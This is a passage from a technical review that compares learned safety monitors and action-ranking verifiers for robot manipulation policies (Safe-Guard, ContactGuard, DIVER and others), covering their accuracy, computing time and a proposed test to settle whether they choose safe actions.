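Shan and colleagues' Safe-Guard caught more than 90% of hazards in new recordings and cut accidents by more than half on familiar tasks. This study differs in almost every relevant respect from the one in which critics ranked at close to chance, so the two results may not conflict.

| | WAtcher | *Detecting Is Not Choosing* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of unsafe actions | Expert movements altered to cause accidents | The policy's own samples in one situation |
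| Training data | 25,434 windows, 29% hazardous | 46,202 decisions, 3.6% contested |
| Typical hazard | A collision, a slip or a drop | An uninvolved object moves more than 5 mm |
| Main measure | Accuracy across all windows | AUROC among candidates in one situation |
| After a rejection | Retreat and ask the policy again | Another candidate or a lift |

Neither study ran the other's test, so any conclusion drawn from these differences is an inference. Aiming a gripper into the table changes a movement far more than a new random sample does, so Shan and colleagues' unsafe actions were probably easier to tell from safe ones. Safe-Guard also never has to choose between proposals. If Bolla's fallback results carry over to WAtcher's tasks, recognising danger and backing off could account for much of the improvement.

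That can't be the whole explanation, because Safe-Guard's verdicts do depend on the proposed action. But the paired actions in its benchmark don't show whether it could separate two similar proposals from the same policy, because those pairs come from the same pipeline of altered expert movements.

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) provides evidence from a real two-armed robot. Half a second before the gripper closes, the monitor uses a latent world model to predict the situation half a second after it closes. In 50 attempts at each of four kinds of grasp, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.83 to 0.86 from the current images alone and 0.90 to 0.97 from the predicted future.

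Another test replaced the planned movement in successful attempts with one from a failed attempt, leaving the images unchanged. The predicted risk rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the grasp. The score therefore responds to the action, but nobody carried out the substituted movements to check whether the new scores were right. The AUROCs are pooled over attempts, each with only one planned action, so they don't measure how well the model chooses between actions in the same situation.

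In two other studies, having learned models choose the action helped, but the aim in both was to complete the task rather than to avoid harm.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, let a world model pick among eight proposals from a VLA policy. Success on 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks with room to improve, the model achieved 82% of the gain that an exact simulator did. An untrained model did worse than the policy alone, so the gain came from the learned predictions. But at each stage, the model needed an image from an expert's demonstration showing what the scene should look like a few steps later. On tasks with new objects or new kinds of movement, success stayed near zero with or without the world model.

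Their ranking tests also support the idea that the source of the alternatives matters. When the world model predicted all the way to the target, it ranked an expert's actions above random ones almost perfectly with each of the five image encoders they tried. At that prediction length, the encoders differed only when the alternatives were slightly altered versions of the expert's own actions. Samples from a single policy are probably closer to these altered actions than to random ones.

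Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, start from the observation that most moments in a task offer no real choice. While an arm moves through empty space, every candidate is much the same, but just before a grasp the candidates diverge. Their verifier learns from whole attempts that succeeded or failed, and they give each moment a training weight of

weight = *e*<sup>βs</sup>

where *s* measures how much the policy's candidates differ at that moment, compared with the rest of the attempt, and β sets how strongly this counts. On a real arm, the robot completed 56 of 96 attempts without a verifier, 63 with one trained on all moments equally and 69 with the weighted one. The step from 63 to 69 could be chance, although simulated tasks showed the same order.

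A similar method might improve safety critics, whose training data contained only 1,641 contested decisions, all from one policy. Bolla's checks are mildly discouraging. Giving the contested decisions more weight made no measurable difference, and adding more of them improved the ranking slightly but did not detectably increase the rate of safe choices. Bolla notes that Park and colleagues' method remains untested for safety.

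Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side, since their learned ranking halved collisions without any fixed rules. The candidate actions came from a policy, a motion planner and a library of skills, which probably made them more varied than samples from one policy. Zhong and colleagues planned to test directly whether the ranking picked safer actions than the policy's first choice, but did not run the test.

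### Computing time

A correct answer is useful only if it arrives before the movement does.

| Check | Time per decision | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' grasp monitor | 22 ms | 33 ms |
| Safe-Guard | 32 ms, plus 92 ms for the policy | About half a second on the real arm |
| Zhong and colleagues' ranking of 16 actions, on the robot | 590 ms | No fixed limit, as the robot does not wait for it |
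| Exact simulator, first choice safe | 0.3 to 0.4 s | 0.25 s |
| Exact simulator, first choice unsafe | 5 to 8 s | 0.25 s |

The learned checks are fast partly because they do less work. Safe-Guard scores only one proposal, and scoring 16 one after another would take about half a second. Zhong and colleagues run their ranking in the background and the robot uses the latest result, so only the fixed shield, which takes 14 ms, has to keep up with the movement. Park and colleagues' verifier scores candidates in about 1 ms because it reuses features the policy has already computed. In the same comparison, a verifier based on a vision-language model took 743 ms and made worse choices.

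The exact simulator is too slow even when nothing is wrong. With π<sub>0.5</sub>, the filter replaces the first choice about once every five to seven seconds of movement on average, and each such search takes 5 to 8 seconds. The searches alone would keep a real robot waiting about as long as it moves, and the routine checks would add more than a second of waiting for every second of movement. The experiments paused the simulated world during each search, but a real mug would keep slipping while the robot waited. The times are from one machine with eight virtual processors, and running the candidates in parallel on better hardware would shorten them. The simulator also needs exact positions and friction, which faster computing would not supply.

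### A test that could settle it

The most direct test would compare Safe-Guard, the grasp monitor and Bolla's critics on the same decisions. Researchers would save a simulated scene, draw 16 proposed actions from a policy, run each one from that state, and keep the scene only if some actions were safe and others unsafe. Each check would then rank the 16 actions, with a critic that doesn't receive the action as input serving as the baseline. A few hundred scenes would be enough to tell a useful ranking from a near-random one, since Bolla's 289 gave margins of only a few hundredths. The scenes should come from several policies and include objects absent from the training data.

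A high score for ranking actions within the same situation would mean that Bolla's critics failed because of their training data or design, and that better ones could choose the safe action. If Safe-Guard ranked actions near chance and still prevented accidents, it would be doing so by recognising danger and retreating. To separate the effects of choosing and retreating while the robot is working, researchers could compare three versions that intervene equally often: one that chooses another candidate action, one that retreats when the proposed action looks dangerous, and one that retreats when the situation looks dangerous, whatever the action.

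A smaller version of this test could be run on a real arm. An experimenter would run one of the policy's proposed actions, put the mug and bowls back in their starting positions, run a second, and see whether the check had picked the one that left the bowls standing. The bowls would have to be returned to within a millimetre or two, because on LIBERO-Spatial an error of that size was enough to change which action was safe.
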